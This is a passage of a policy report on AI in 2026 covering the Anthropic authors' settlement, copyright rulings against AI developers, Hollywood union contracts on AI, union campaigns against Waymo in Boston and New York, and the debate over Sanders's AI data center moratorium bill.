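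The two sides agreed on terms in August 2025, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on July 20, 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 per work before fees and costs, four times the usual minimum. The list of works is much shorter than seven million partly because it includes only books whose owners had registered them with the US Copyright Office in time.

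By mid-April 2026, authors and publishers had claimed 91.3% of the works. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) cites estimates that participation in class action settlements averages below 10%. Money for unclaimed works goes to the claimants. After the legal fees and expenses the judge allowed, the settlement comes to roughly $3,100 for each work claimed by that date, which authors often have to share with their publishers.

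Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded from two pirate sites, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and any copies made from them, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them. It can keep its scanned books and all its models. Some authors had asked the judge to make Anthropic delete models or stop training on scanned books. Martínez-Olguín overruled them because the settlement could not provide either remedy.

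No released model appears to have been affected. Anthropic told the court that it had not used any part of the two pirated collections to train a commercially released language model, but Fortune (2026) reported that the company had used pirated copies to train Claude. The 2025 ruling suggests that Anthropic trained on some of them, since Alsup wrote that "not every copy" was used for training, according to Loeb & Loeb (2025). Both accounts can be true if the models trained on pirated copies were never commercially released.

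Anthropic's statement also doesn't mention Books3, a third pirated collection that Publishers Weekly lists among the company's sources, and the judge recorded the statement without testing it. Still, the settlement doesn't require Anthropic to withdraw or retrain anything.

The authors gave up only their claims about copying before August 25, 2025. They can still sue over later copying, or over any passages from their books that Claude reproduces. Other developers remain exposed to lawsuits because a settlement sets no precedent, as The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* notes.

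### The settlement and Anthropic's computing costs

Anthropic is paying the settlement in four installments. AI Law Wiki lists $300 million due in October 2025, $300 million after final approval, and $450 million each in September 2026 and September 2027.

When Anthropic agreed to the $1.5 billion settlement, it was earning revenue at a rate of more than $5 billion a year, so the settlement equaled up to three and a half months' revenue. The burden shrank quickly as the company grew. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent the Colossus sites from SpaceX. The whole settlement equals about five weeks of that rent, and the September 2026 installment equals about 11 days.

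Even these figures probably overstate the delay. The settlement would have slowed Anthropic that much only if the company had cut its spending on chips by the full amount, and it can raise more money instead because investors are eager to fund it. Although large by publishing standards, the settlement is fairly small for a leading AI developer.

### Rulings that went other ways

Courts elsewhere have reached different conclusions, and the most important American case is still undecided.

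| Case | Decision | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (US appeals court, September 2026) | Copying legal summaries to build a competing search tool was not fair use | The appeal settled liability, not damages |
| *New York Times v. OpenAI* (federal court in New York) | No ruling yet on whether training was fair use | Publishers seek damages for each article |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* (Munich, November 2025) | A model that had memorized song lyrics contained copies of them | Injunction and liability for damages, subject to appeal |
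| *Getty v. Stability AI* (London, November 2025) | An image model was not itself an infringing copy; some outputs infringed trademarks | None for copyright; Getty appealed |

Ross Intelligence, a startup, used headnotes (short summaries of points of law) from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw to develop a legal search tool. A trial judge found that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes, according to the ABA Journal, and an appeals court upheld the decision on September 29, 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes this as the first American appeals ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

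The ruling may not extend to chatbots. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, points out that Ross's tool did not generate text, used material with little creativity and competed directly with Westlaw. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the appeals court stressed this was not a generative AI case.

Developers should worry most about how the case treats the market for training data. The trial judge counted Thomson Reuters' lost chance to license its data as a harm, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. If other courts apply this reasoning to books and news, every licensing deal an AI company signs could become evidence that other companies should have paid too. Madigan expects the appeals decision to help rights holders (*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative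 AI Defendants Worried*, 2026). Authors Alliance, a group that favors broad fair use, criticized the decision in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026).

The *New York Times* case could cost far more than the Anthropic settlement. The newspaper sued OpenAI in December 2023. It and other news publishers now assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). Damages would be $8.1 billion at $750 per work, or about $32 billion at the $3,000 per work that Anthropic is paying. OpenAI disputes who owns millions of the articles, whether they were properly registered and whether damages should apply to each one.

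The newspaper's original complaint also asked the court to order the destruction of models trained on its articles. Destroying models still in use would slow an AI company much more than a payment would. But nearly three years after the complaint, the judge has not decided whether the training was fair use, and OpenAI has replaced the models it was selling then. An order would have to cover the newer models to have much effect.

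OpenAI defends itself partly by arguing that ChatGPT rarely repeats articles. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), the company says in a brief that its expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in a sample of 20 million conversations. That figure is relevant to whether ChatGPT replaces a newspaper, but it is not a defense against the complaint that OpenAI copied the articles in the first place.

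Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports that the federal government sided with OpenAI, telling the judge that training on copyrighted text should not expose developers to broad liability. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took a middle position. It argued that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. If the judge agrees with Wikimedia, OpenAI might have to change how ChatGPT searches the web but could keep training as before.

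European courts have disagreed about whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did, because they could reproduce the lyrics of nine German songs almost exactly. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held that Stability AI's image generator stored no copies of Getty's photographs. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* describes Getty's attempt to overturn that decision in the Court of Appeal in November 2026.

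If courts adopt the Munich view, copyright owners could seek injunctions against the models themselves. A developer might avoid this by preventing its models from memorizing long passages, which is a smaller burden than giving up the data. Courts can also rule only on what a chatbot writes. In November 2026, an adviser to the European Union's highest court suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives infringing answers, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

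Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself during the trial because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. Copyright law applies country by country, so a company that fears one country's rules can train in another. Japan and Singapore have broad exceptions for copying works to train AI. As with data centers, strict rules in one place may move training elsewhere instead of preventing it.

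### Small and open developers

Copyright litigation has hurt Ross much more than Anthropic. In December 2020, more than five years before the appeals court ruled, Ross announced that it would shut down because the lawsuit had left it unable to raise money. Thomson Reuters argued that Ross had obtained the headnotes through another company after being refused a license, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide*. A small developer can therefore face both legal bills it can't pay and a copyright owner that refuses to license its material.

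A general requirement to license would probably widen this gap. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI's agreement with the publisher News Corp could be worth more than $250 million over five years. OpenAI can spread that cost over hundreds of millions of users. Publishers could charge startups less, but they have little reason to spend months negotiating a small deal.

Developers who give their models away have no sales revenue to pay royalties with. Those who also publish their training data are easier to challenge than companies that keep it secret, because copyright owners can easily find their works in it. In 2023, a Danish anti-piracy group got the Books3 dataset removed from the site that hosted it, after open developers had used the dataset for years.

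Developers can train a model without unlicensed text. In 2025, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI and its partners trained two small models only on public-domain and openly licensed material. The models performed about as well as a Meta model of the same size from 2023. That result doesn't show how much capability a frontier developer would lose by giving up unlicensed text, because it could pay to license some of that text, which a nonprofit usually can't.

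Copyright might therefore reduce the number of AI developers without slowing the leading ones much. This is less of a concern under Alsup's ruling, because a startup can buy and scan books too.

### Payment and consent

Copyright owners who mainly want payment have little reason to obstruct a company that pays them. Anthropic, for example, paid the authors to settle their case and continued training models.

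Many creators reply that payment doesn't address their main objection. Copyright normally lets authors decide whether to sell their work and at what price. A company that copies first and pays later in effect forces the author to sell. An author who expects AI to replace human writers may not want to help train it for $3,000 or any other sum. These creators want a right to refuse, which Hollywood's unions have pursued through their contracts.

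Some authors who objected to the Anthropic settlement hold this view. They asked for the deletion of models and an end to training on scanned books. Few authors opted out. The court received 350 valid requests, covering 1,802 works, or less than 0.4% of the list. But accepting the money doesn't amount to consent, because Anthropic had already copied the books, and an author who turned down the payment would have had to sue alone or get nothing.

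A rule requiring developers to get copyright owners' consent before training would slow them more than damages do, partly because finding the owners takes so long. To distribute the money from the Anthropic settlement, its administrator gathered contact details from authors' groups, more than 170 publishers and commercial databases, then wrote to almost 595,000 potential claimants. The administrator expected the work to cost about $15 million. A developer that needed consent would have to do similar work before training, and would have to reach far more people for the open web.

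No single author's refusal would hold back a frontier model, because developers could train on other books. Refusals by large publishers or owners of news archives would matter more. They may also refuse for commercial reasons, as Thomson Reuters could when a cheaper competitor wanted its headnotes.

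## Unions, Hollywood contracts and driverless cars

The authors in the Anthropic case sued over copying that had already happened. Hollywood's writers and actors could bargain over AI in advance because their unions can shut down film and television production. Both unions went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios use AI. Transport unions want similar limits on driverless cars, but they have to get them from lawmakers.

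### The 2023 strikes

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) went on strike in May 2023. It had proposed that studios not use AI to write or rewrite scripts. According to VICE's *The Hollywood Writers Strike Is Over and Yes Studios Can Use AI*, the studios' bargaining group rejected this and offered annual meetings about technology instead. The studios agreed to firmer terms on AI in September, after the strike had lasted almost five months.

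Under the contract summarized in WGA (2023), AI-generated text does not count as a writer's work or as source material. Without this rule, a studio could generate a rough draft and hire a writer to "rewrite" it, which generally pays less than writing an original script. Studios must also tell writers if any material they give them is AI-generated. They can't require writers to use AI software, but writers may choose to use it if the studio consents.

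The contract left open whether anyone may train AI on members' scripts, but the WGA reserved the right to argue that the contract or the law forbids it.

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, went on strike in July 2023 and settled in November. Its main concern was digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of a performer's face, body or voice. As Understanding AI notes, actors won control over whether studios make replicas of them and a right to payment if they do. For a replica made during a job, the studio generally pays for the days the actor would have worked, so it saves little by using the copy. The contract was much weaker on synthetic performers, which are characters that AI generates without copying any particular actor. Studios only had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

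### The 2026 contracts

Both unions negotiated new contracts in 2026 without a strike, and the contracts last four years instead of the usual three. The writers' contract runs until May 1, 2030, and the WGA (2026) reported that 90.38% of voting members approved it.

The writers' new four-year agreement with the studios keeps the 2023 protections and adds one rule about AI training. According to the WGA's *Know Your Rights*, a studio that licenses scripts, or the productions based on them, to a developer of commercial AI must now give the union written notice that states any payment for writers. *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (Italy Meets Hollywood, 2026) reports that the union wanted guaranteed payment but the studios refused. An AI company can therefore still pay a studio for scripts without the writers' consent.

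The actors won limits on synthetic performers. *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* reports that producers may now use one only if it brings "significant additional value" compared with a live actor or that actor's digital replica. The union expects this wording, backed by arbitration, to confine synthetic performers to a few unusual cases. But arbitrators will have to decide what "significant" means, and producers may find the test easier to meet as the technology improves.

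In exchange, actors have no right to strike over AI until 2030, according to RedShark News' *No more strikes?*. AI performers could become much cheaper and more convincing before then. About 91% of voters approved the contract, but turnout was 19%, half the 38% that SAG-AFTRA (2023) recorded for the previous one.

One Hollywood contract does restrict training. SAG-AFTRA says that its 2025 commercials contract forbids using performers' data to train AI without their consent. This could affect companies that train voice or video models on advertising footage, but it matters little for models trained mainly on text and code. The contract also binds the companies that make commercials, not every AI developer that finds the commercials online.

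### How unions kept driverless taxis out of Boston

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, carries paying passengers in driverless cars. It wants to do the same in Boston, but Massachusetts must first legalize fully driverless cars. Unions can therefore keep Waymo's service out by persuading legislators not to change the law.

In June 2025, the Teamsters (2025), a union with many truck and delivery drivers, asked the legislature to pass a bill requiring a human operator in every autonomous car or truck that carries passengers or goods, and to reject another bill that Waymo supported. Such a rule lets a company test its software but removes the main financial reason to use it, since the company has to pay for both the technology and a person in the vehicle.

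The legislature shelved both sides' bills. A House committee sent its versions to further study in April 2026, and the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate, No. 3245* (2026) did the same to the Senate versions on July 31. MASSterList's *Speed bump for Waymo* describes such a study as a dead end. Waymo still can't run its service, even though the law the unions wanted did not pass.

Governor Maura Healey's administration had considered another way to let Waymo into the state. Eric Paley, the state's economic development secretary and an early investor in Uber, wanted an economic development bill to permit driverless cars. *Maura Healey drops driverless-car plan after labor pushback* (Bennett, 2026) reports that union leaders rejected the idea when they met Paley in April and May 2026, and that the administration dropped it. Neither chamber of the legislature put it back.

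The timing helped the unions. Governor Healey was seeking re-election in 2026, and in May of that year Massachusetts certified the country's first union of ride-hailing drivers, which represents nearly 70,000 people. At a rally to celebrate the new union, a member stood behind Healey with a sign reading "Waymo Keep Out", according to MASSterList's *Healey scores union points*. *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Mark Fagan of the Harvard Kennedy School, who called unions "a pretty substantial voting bloc".

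Boston's city council has considered stricter rules. Transport Topics' *Boston Weighs Clampdown on Robotaxis in Threat to Waymo* describes an ordinance that would ban driverless cars until the city had studied their effect on drivers' jobs, then require a human operator in each one. Union representatives would sit on the committee in charge of the study, according to Reason's *Union-Backed Boston Ordinance Would Require Drivers in Driverless Waymos* (2025), so people whose jobs are at stake would help decide when the study was finished. The council postponed a vote. A Waymo spokesperson complained that the city would be banning the cars "based entirely on vibes", according to The Daily Upside's *Boston Wages War on Waymo*.

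The unions seem to have public support. In a March 2026 poll of 500 Massachusetts voters, three-quarters opposed driverless vehicles and 68% favored requiring a human operator. A coalition of unions paid for the poll, which is a reason for caution. Waymo replied that opinion reverses once people can ride in the cars. If so, the unions gain from keeping the service out as long as they can, because voters who have never used it are less likely to want it.

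### New York, Minneapolis and the cities that allow driverless taxis

*New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) attributes Waymo's failure there to opposition from the mayor, the taxi lobby and labor unions. Many of the city's taxi drivers had borrowed heavily to buy medallions, the licenses to operate a yellow cab, and the price of a medallion collapsed after an earlier competitor, Uber, arrived.

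Governor Hochul had proposed allowing driverless taxis in New York State outside the city, but abandoned the plan early in the 2026 legislative session. Jefferson (2026), in *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*, reports that Waymo spent $1.1 million lobbying the state in the first half of the year. Uber and a group it backed spent far more and got most of the insurance changes they wanted. Money may explain part of the difference in results, but Waymo's request also threatened organized drivers' jobs. In September, a new Waymo-backed group that includes well-known former officials began campaigning for driverless cars in the state.

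Unions nearly won a human-operator rule in Minneapolis, where the city council passed an ordinance in October 2026 that would have required a person in every autonomous vehicle. Rogelberg (2026), in *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles that Minneapolis is considering requiring*, had reported that these "safety monitors" would earn at least the minimum wage. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance, and the council failed to override the veto on October 15, according to FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares* (2026).

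The table shows how closely service follows the rules.

| Place | Rules in late 2026 | Service |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | No state permission for fully driverless cars | Waymo tests with a human operator |
| New York City | City and state must approve tests of autonomous cars | No driverless taxis; Tesla tests a supervised system with a driver |
| Minneapolis | Mayor vetoed the human-operator rule; unions want a state study before lawmakers authorize the cars | Waymo plans to expand there |
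| San Francisco, Phoenix and Houston | Driverless taxis may operate | Waymo carries passengers |
| Six cities in Texas and Florida | Driverless taxis may operate | Tesla launched driverless Cybercabs in September 2026 |

By June 2026, Waymo was operating in ten American cities. Local opposition has kept it out of Boston and New York, two valuable markets, but has not stopped it from growing. *Autonomous Tesla Cybercabs hit the streets of New York City* (Khalifeh, 2026) describes the same model of car running with a driver in New York and without one in Texas and Florida. The technology was ready enough for Tesla to sell rides, so the difference is mostly due to what each place permits.

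### The safety cost of keeping driverless cars out

Drivers' unions argue that driverless cars are dangerous as well as bad for jobs. They have some evidence, including a crash outside an elementary school in Santa Monica that prompted a federal investigation of Waymo. They also point to things only a person can do. In The Boston Globe's *Driverless car policy facing union, industry traffic jam* (2025), Uber driver Chiem Klot described taking a badly injured passenger to the emergency room.

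But the overall crash figures favor Waymo. In July 2026, a Hunter College research team led by Sam Schwartz, a former New York traffic commissioner, reported that Waymo's cars were less safe than the city's for-hire vehicles. The team retracted the report after Waymo pointed out serious errors. In the revised version, Waymo had 62% fewer crashes with injuries and 87% fewer with serious injuries or deaths (Nessen, 2026, *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*). Schwartz is a prominent skeptic of driverless cars and still sees problems with them, so bias toward Waymo is unlikely to explain the result.

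If driverless taxis replaced 5% of New York's for-hire trips and were as safe there as the revised study implies, injury crashes involving for-hire vehicles would fall by about 3%. Each year of delay would forgo that reduction, and the benefit would grow with the fleet. But the benefit might be smaller than the study suggests, because Waymo has no passenger service in New York and its record comes from other cities. Jessica Giannino, the Massachusetts representative who sponsored the House human-operator bill, argues that Boston's roads are unlike those where the cars already work.

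According to Agency Checklists (2026), Paley calls adopting driverless cars a "moral imperative" and compares them to a vaccine that nobody would withhold to protect emergency room jobs. Drivers can reply that nobody has offered to replace their income. A government could address both concerns by allowing the cars and compensating drivers, but the Massachusetts unions have campaigned to keep a human in the car.

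### The split between construction unions and other unions

Construction unions, by contrast, benefit from data centers, because building a large campus takes hundreds or thousands of electricians, pipefitters and other workers. Union members often speak in favor of these projects at local hearings. The split was clearest in New York, where the pipe trades' union opposed the legislature's pause on data centers while taxi drivers and their allies fought to keep Waymo out.

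These positions can coexist because keeping driverless taxis out of New York City doesn't harm pipefitters, and a new data center upstate doesn't directly replace taxi drivers. Unions can therefore support one another's campaigns as long as the demands concern how employers use AI, but they divide over proposals to stop building data centers.

This makes it hard for the AFL-CIO to back a halt, because the federation includes construction unions as well as SAG-AFTRA. In its October 2025 AI agenda, the federation asked for stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses at work, copyright protection and more transparency, but not for a pause in AI development. Its state branches make similar demands. In March 2026, the Minnesota AFL-CIO joined the Teamsters in calling for a study of safety and jobs before the state authorized driverless cars, according to Axios' *Debate over driverless cars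 heats up at Minnesota's Capitol* (2026).

Few unions have raised the concern that humans could lose control of AI, although SAG-AFTRA endorsed a California AI safety bill in 2024. The journalist Brian Merchant told Understanding AI that many in the labor movement see AI as the latest form of automation or surveillance. He also said that Senator Bernie Sanders's warnings about existential risk had alienated some people on the labor left.

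### Whether labor limits reduce investment in AI

Almost none of these limits stop a company from training a model. Even under a rule requiring a human operator, Waymo can collect driving data in Boston and improve its software. Unions could still slow frontier research indirectly, by reducing the revenue investors expect and therefore the amount of computing they will pay for.

The sums so far are small. If Waymo could run 10,000 taxis in Boston and New York, and each brought in $100,000 a year, being kept out of those cities would cost Waymo $1 billion in annual revenue. Alphabet's revenue exceeded $400 billion in 2025, so the loss would be about a quarter of 1%. The annual loss would also be less than Anthropic pays SpaceX each month for the Colossus sites. It might discourage Alphabet from building more taxis, but it is unlikely to change how much Google spends on its Gemini models.

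Hollywood's contracts probably cost AI companies even less, because they leave studios free to buy AI tools. Writers can use AI with a studio's consent, and studios can use replicas of actors who agree and are paid. When computing is scarce, an AI company that loses a studio's business can sell the capacity to another customer or use it for training.

The argument is stronger if limits like these spread. Investors are paying for data centers partly because they expect AI to do a large share of the work people now do. Rules that required a human in every automated job would undermine that expectation, and companies might build far fewer data centers. Union contracts alone can't spread such limits that widely in the United States, where about 6% of private-sector workers belong to a union. Few of those members are programmers, whose employers are among the biggest customers for frontier models.

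Laws could reach many more workplaces. The Massachusetts campaign succeeded with the help of a large drivers' union, in an election year, against a service that still needed the state's permission. Most office software needs no such permission, so unions trying to limit it would have to persuade lawmakers to act. They failed to do that in Massachusetts even for driverless cars.

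## The federal data center moratorium bill and the split among safety advocates

Unions, towns and copyright owners can each restrict part of the AI industry, but Congress could stop data center construction nationwide. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced on March 25, would do so until Congress passed a long list of protections. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced the bill with Sanders and introduced a House version in June.

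The idea of a data center moratorium came from the environmental movement. Food & Water Watch began calling for a national halt to new data centers in October 2025, and Mitch Jones, one of its directors, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most people had dismissed the idea at first. Sanders added safety as a second purpose, and *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) describes the bill as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". People who fear a catastrophe from AI disagree about whether the bill would make one less likely.

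### What the bill would stop

The bill would ban building or upgrading AI data centers from the day it became law, even where work had already begun. New York's order, by contrast, exempts projects with complete applications.

Under the U.S. Senate text, a site is an AI data center if it develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. A site above 20 megawatts also counts if it can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cools individual components with liquid. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a technology policy group, objects that many ordinary cloud data centers fit this description and that AI made up only about a quarter of data center workloads in 2025. But a narrower definition would be easier to evade, because a developer could build a general-purpose site and use it for AI later.

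Companies could keep using every existing data center, for training as well as inference. How much they could add to those sites depends on what counts as "upgrading", which the bill also leaves undefined. If it includes replacing old chips with new ones, American compute would stay close to its current level; otherwise, companies could keep installing faster chips in existing buildings. Either way, they could improve their algorithms and prepare power supplies for when construction resumed. Some safety advocates therefore expect even a year's freeze to delay frontier AI by only months.

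The halt has no end date. It would last until Congress passes laws that meet eight conditions, and one of those laws would have to end the halt explicitly.

| Condition for ending the halt | What it applies to | Who wants it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal approval before release | AI products | Safety advocates, child-safety and civil rights groups |
| Policies to prevent job losses from AI | The economy | Unions |
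| Sharing AI companies' wealth with the public | AI companies | Unions and much of the left |
| No increase in consumers' utility bills | Later data centers | Electricity customers |
| No harm to the climate or environment | Later data centers | Environmental groups |
| Local power to approve or reject a project | Later data centers | Neighbors |
| No government subsidies | Later data centers | Opponents of tax breaks |
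| Union jobs at prevailing wages | Later data centers | Construction unions |

Nothing in the bill deals with copyright. Only the first condition concerns the safety of AI itself, and it covers products before their release. A company could still train a dangerous model and use it internally without anyone's approval. Several of the other conditions would be very hard to meet. For example, no law can easily guarantee that a gas-powered data center won't worsen climate change. The halt could therefore last for years, although Congress could repeal it without meeting any of the conditions.

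The bill would require the Energy Department to publish quarterly reports on each AI data center's water, energy, emissions, noise, wages and finances. The reports would not have to include the number of chips or what the company uses them for, which outsiders would need to know to distinguish frontier training from ordinary inference.

The bill also restricts exports, so that a halt in the United States does not move the computing abroad. The Commerce Department would have to block sales of chips, computers, networking equipment and storage systems for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. Probably no country has laws that combine approval of AI products with job protections and local vetoes over data centers, so the ban would at first apply to allies as well as China. It would not take back chips already abroad.

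### The bill's fate in Congress

On the day Sanders introduced the bill, the Associated Press reported that it was unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). Understanding AI reported that one professional forecaster gave it a "less than zero" chance. The Senate sent its version to the commerce committee. The House version went to two committees on June 24, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), and Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) reports nine cosponsors, all Democrats. Neither chamber has passed the bill. Both versions will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, after which the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

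### Leicht's case against a halt

About a week after the bill was introduced, Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, published one of the most detailed arguments against it, *Press Play To Continue*. Leicht argues that even people who care only about catastrophic risk should oppose the bill. Leicht thinks AI development is going better than anyone had reason to expect, because frontier AI needs huge data centers that governments can find and regulate, several private companies share the lead, and democracies control most of the supply chain. Leicht says a halt could disrupt all three conditions.

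Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so a moratorium would need support from moderates, but its supporters come mainly from the left and right flanks. The Republican senator Josh Hawley, for example, said that the sponsors were responding to "the real concern people have". Leicht notes that earlier ideas with this kind of support, such as a cap on credit card interest rates, made little progress. Moderates may also attack the moratorium to show that their own proposals aren't hostile to technology. Within hours of the bill's introduction, moderate Democrats such as Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman had rejected it, using terms such as "idiocy" and "China First".

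Later events only partly support Leicht. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported in August that likely Democratic candidates for president were avoiding Sanders's push for a pause. But candidates of both parties in the 2026 midterms had been quicker to embrace proposals such as a data center pause, because voters had turned sharply against data centers. A candidate can support a pause without supporting all eight of Sanders's conditions.

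If the alliance did approach a majority, Leicht expects safety advocates to be its weakest members. Groups worried about jobs, wealth or the environment have more voters and larger lobbies, so they would win most of the trade-offs. Negotiators might keep the halt but drop the export ban, or regulate the release of models but not their internal development. The bill already leaves internal development unregulated. The House version still included the export ban in June. However, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) describes the dangers of AI products partly as threats to "long-term economic and social stability", where Sanders's summary had "the future of humanity". This is the kind of change Leicht predicted, though the wording of a press release is only slight evidence.

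Leicht thinks timing makes this worse. A halt that reduced catastrophic risk would need an enforceable international treaty, which would take far longer to negotiate than a domestic law. Politicians who want an achievement before the 2028 presidential primaries would pass the domestic halt and leave the treaty for later. The moratorium bill does not provide for a treaty and relies on export limits instead.

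Leicht expects that without a treaty, compute, money and talent would regroup in other countries. A single country that refused to join could become the new center of AI development, and democracies would lose much of their influence over the technology. Export limits would slow this for a while, but companies could pool the chips already abroad and suppliers could gradually move.

Purser cites the precedent of Singapore, which paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022 while Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. The comparison is imperfect because Singapore could not deny those neighbors chips, whereas the United States has considerable power to do so. Purser accepts this but thinks American leverage is shrinking, and objects to using it for labor and environmental rules unrelated to AI safety.

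Some safety advocates who would support a treaty against superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) also worry about the bill's reputation. They think many of the public's complaints about water are exaggerated. Even if the bill never gets a vote, voters and lawmakers could come to see AI safety as a left-wing environmental cause, and later proposals to regulate compute would have to overcome that impression.

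Leicht would start with transparency, safety reporting and whistleblower protection, then build a market for independent audits of AI companies, and regulate further only where those audits found problems. Leicht thinks governments could carry out this plan within months to years. The plan's weakness is that it depends on having that much time. Someone who expects a catastrophe soon may prefer a halt, even a badly designed one, because good audits would come too late.

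### The case for supporting the bill

Supporters reply that the bill has already changed what politicians can propose. In February 2026, after Denver announced a local pause, Sanders recalled in *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction* that people had seen a national halt as "a radical, fringe and Luddite idea" only a few months earlier. The campaign grew from more than 230 groups in a December 2025 letter to Congress to more than 500 in Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium*. Supporters argue that a lawmaker who once seemed extreme for proposing mandatory safety tests now looks moderate beside Sanders.

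Leicht doubts that this works here. A radical proposal helps moderates only if they want a milder version of it, and in the spring they were rejecting the whole idea. Moderates might also borrow Sanders's popular warnings about jobs and leave out his unfamiliar ones about human extinction.

By September, some prominent Democrats seen as possible presidential candidates were rushing out AI proposals, according to Cappelletti (2026), *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. This milder, safety-focused measure is much closer to Leicht's own plan than to a construction halt. But Sanders's moratorium bill may have had little to do with these proposals, because AI companies had also had serious security failures since it was introduced.

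The bill could also create bargaining power. AI companies can now build data centers as long as Congress does nothing, but under a halt they would need Congress to act before they could build again. Every month of deadlock would cost them so much money that they might accept rules they now resist. Understanding AI describes the proposed halt as potential leverage for safety advocates, child-welfare groups and unions. Some safety advocates who don't think a moratorium is good policy would tolerate parts of one in return for a say in what follows.

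Companies would offer the cheapest concessions first. Paying for grid connections would satisfy electricity customers with little effect on AI development, while limits on frontier training would cost the companies much more. Safety advocates would benefit from the leverage only if their allies refused to settle without them. The bill requires all eight conditions to be met, which would help hold the alliance together, but Congress could drop any of them in a final deal.

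Supporters also hope the bill will reach people who aren't moved by technical arguments about alignment. A reader replying to Purser in Asterisk argued that it introduces people who worry about jobs or the environment to larger risks from AI, and that they may listen because it takes their concerns seriously. Those concerns also draw more people than AI safety does. About 200 people attended the largest AI safety protest in American history, in San Francisco on March 21, 2026, while hundreds attended a single planning meeting in Howell Township, which has around 8,000 residents.

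There is little sign so far that concern spreads in this way. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to local data centers grew during 2026 without a matching rise in fear of AI. The surveys did not test the effect of Sanders's message, which few respondents may have heard.

The bill's formal support came mostly from unions and environmental groups. The AAUP, a national association of university professors, endorsed it, joining the nurses' union National Nurses United. In its statement, the AAUP mentions the safety of humanity but also complains that universities are signing expensive contracts with AI companies. Safety advocates were more enthusiastic about Sanders than about the details of the bill. At the San Francisco protest, four days before the bill's introduction, the organizer Michaël Trazzi and others said, "we have Bernie on our side." Their own demand was that AI companies commit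 to pausing if their rivals did too.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether the bill could pass. Supporters mainly value the debate it starts, and most of Leicht's objections concern what would happen if it became law. While the bill has almost no chance of passing, a safety group that endorses it gains allies but risks its reputation with moderates. If it came close to passing, the group would have to decide whether to keep supporting a version without export limits or any control over internal development.

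### The disagreement on the left

Writers on the left also disagree about the halt, for their own reasons. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* calls it "a massive strategic blunder for the Left". It argues that blocking data centers is no substitute for democratic control of how AI develops, and that a halt would probably concentrate wealth further. A halt could do so by letting Google, Microsoft and Amazon keep their existing data centers while preventing smaller companies and public bodies from building any. As computing became scarcer, the owners could charge more for it.

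Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* replies that a moratorium is the only leverage ordinary people have to gain that control. It describes the local protests as a rare working-class coalition that crosses party lines.

Sanders's bill would give communities a veto over later data centers, a real form of democratic control over how land and power are used. It would not give them a say in what AI companies train or sell. Congress would have to create an institution for that. The bill requires federal approval of AI products but does not specify who would grant it.

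### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

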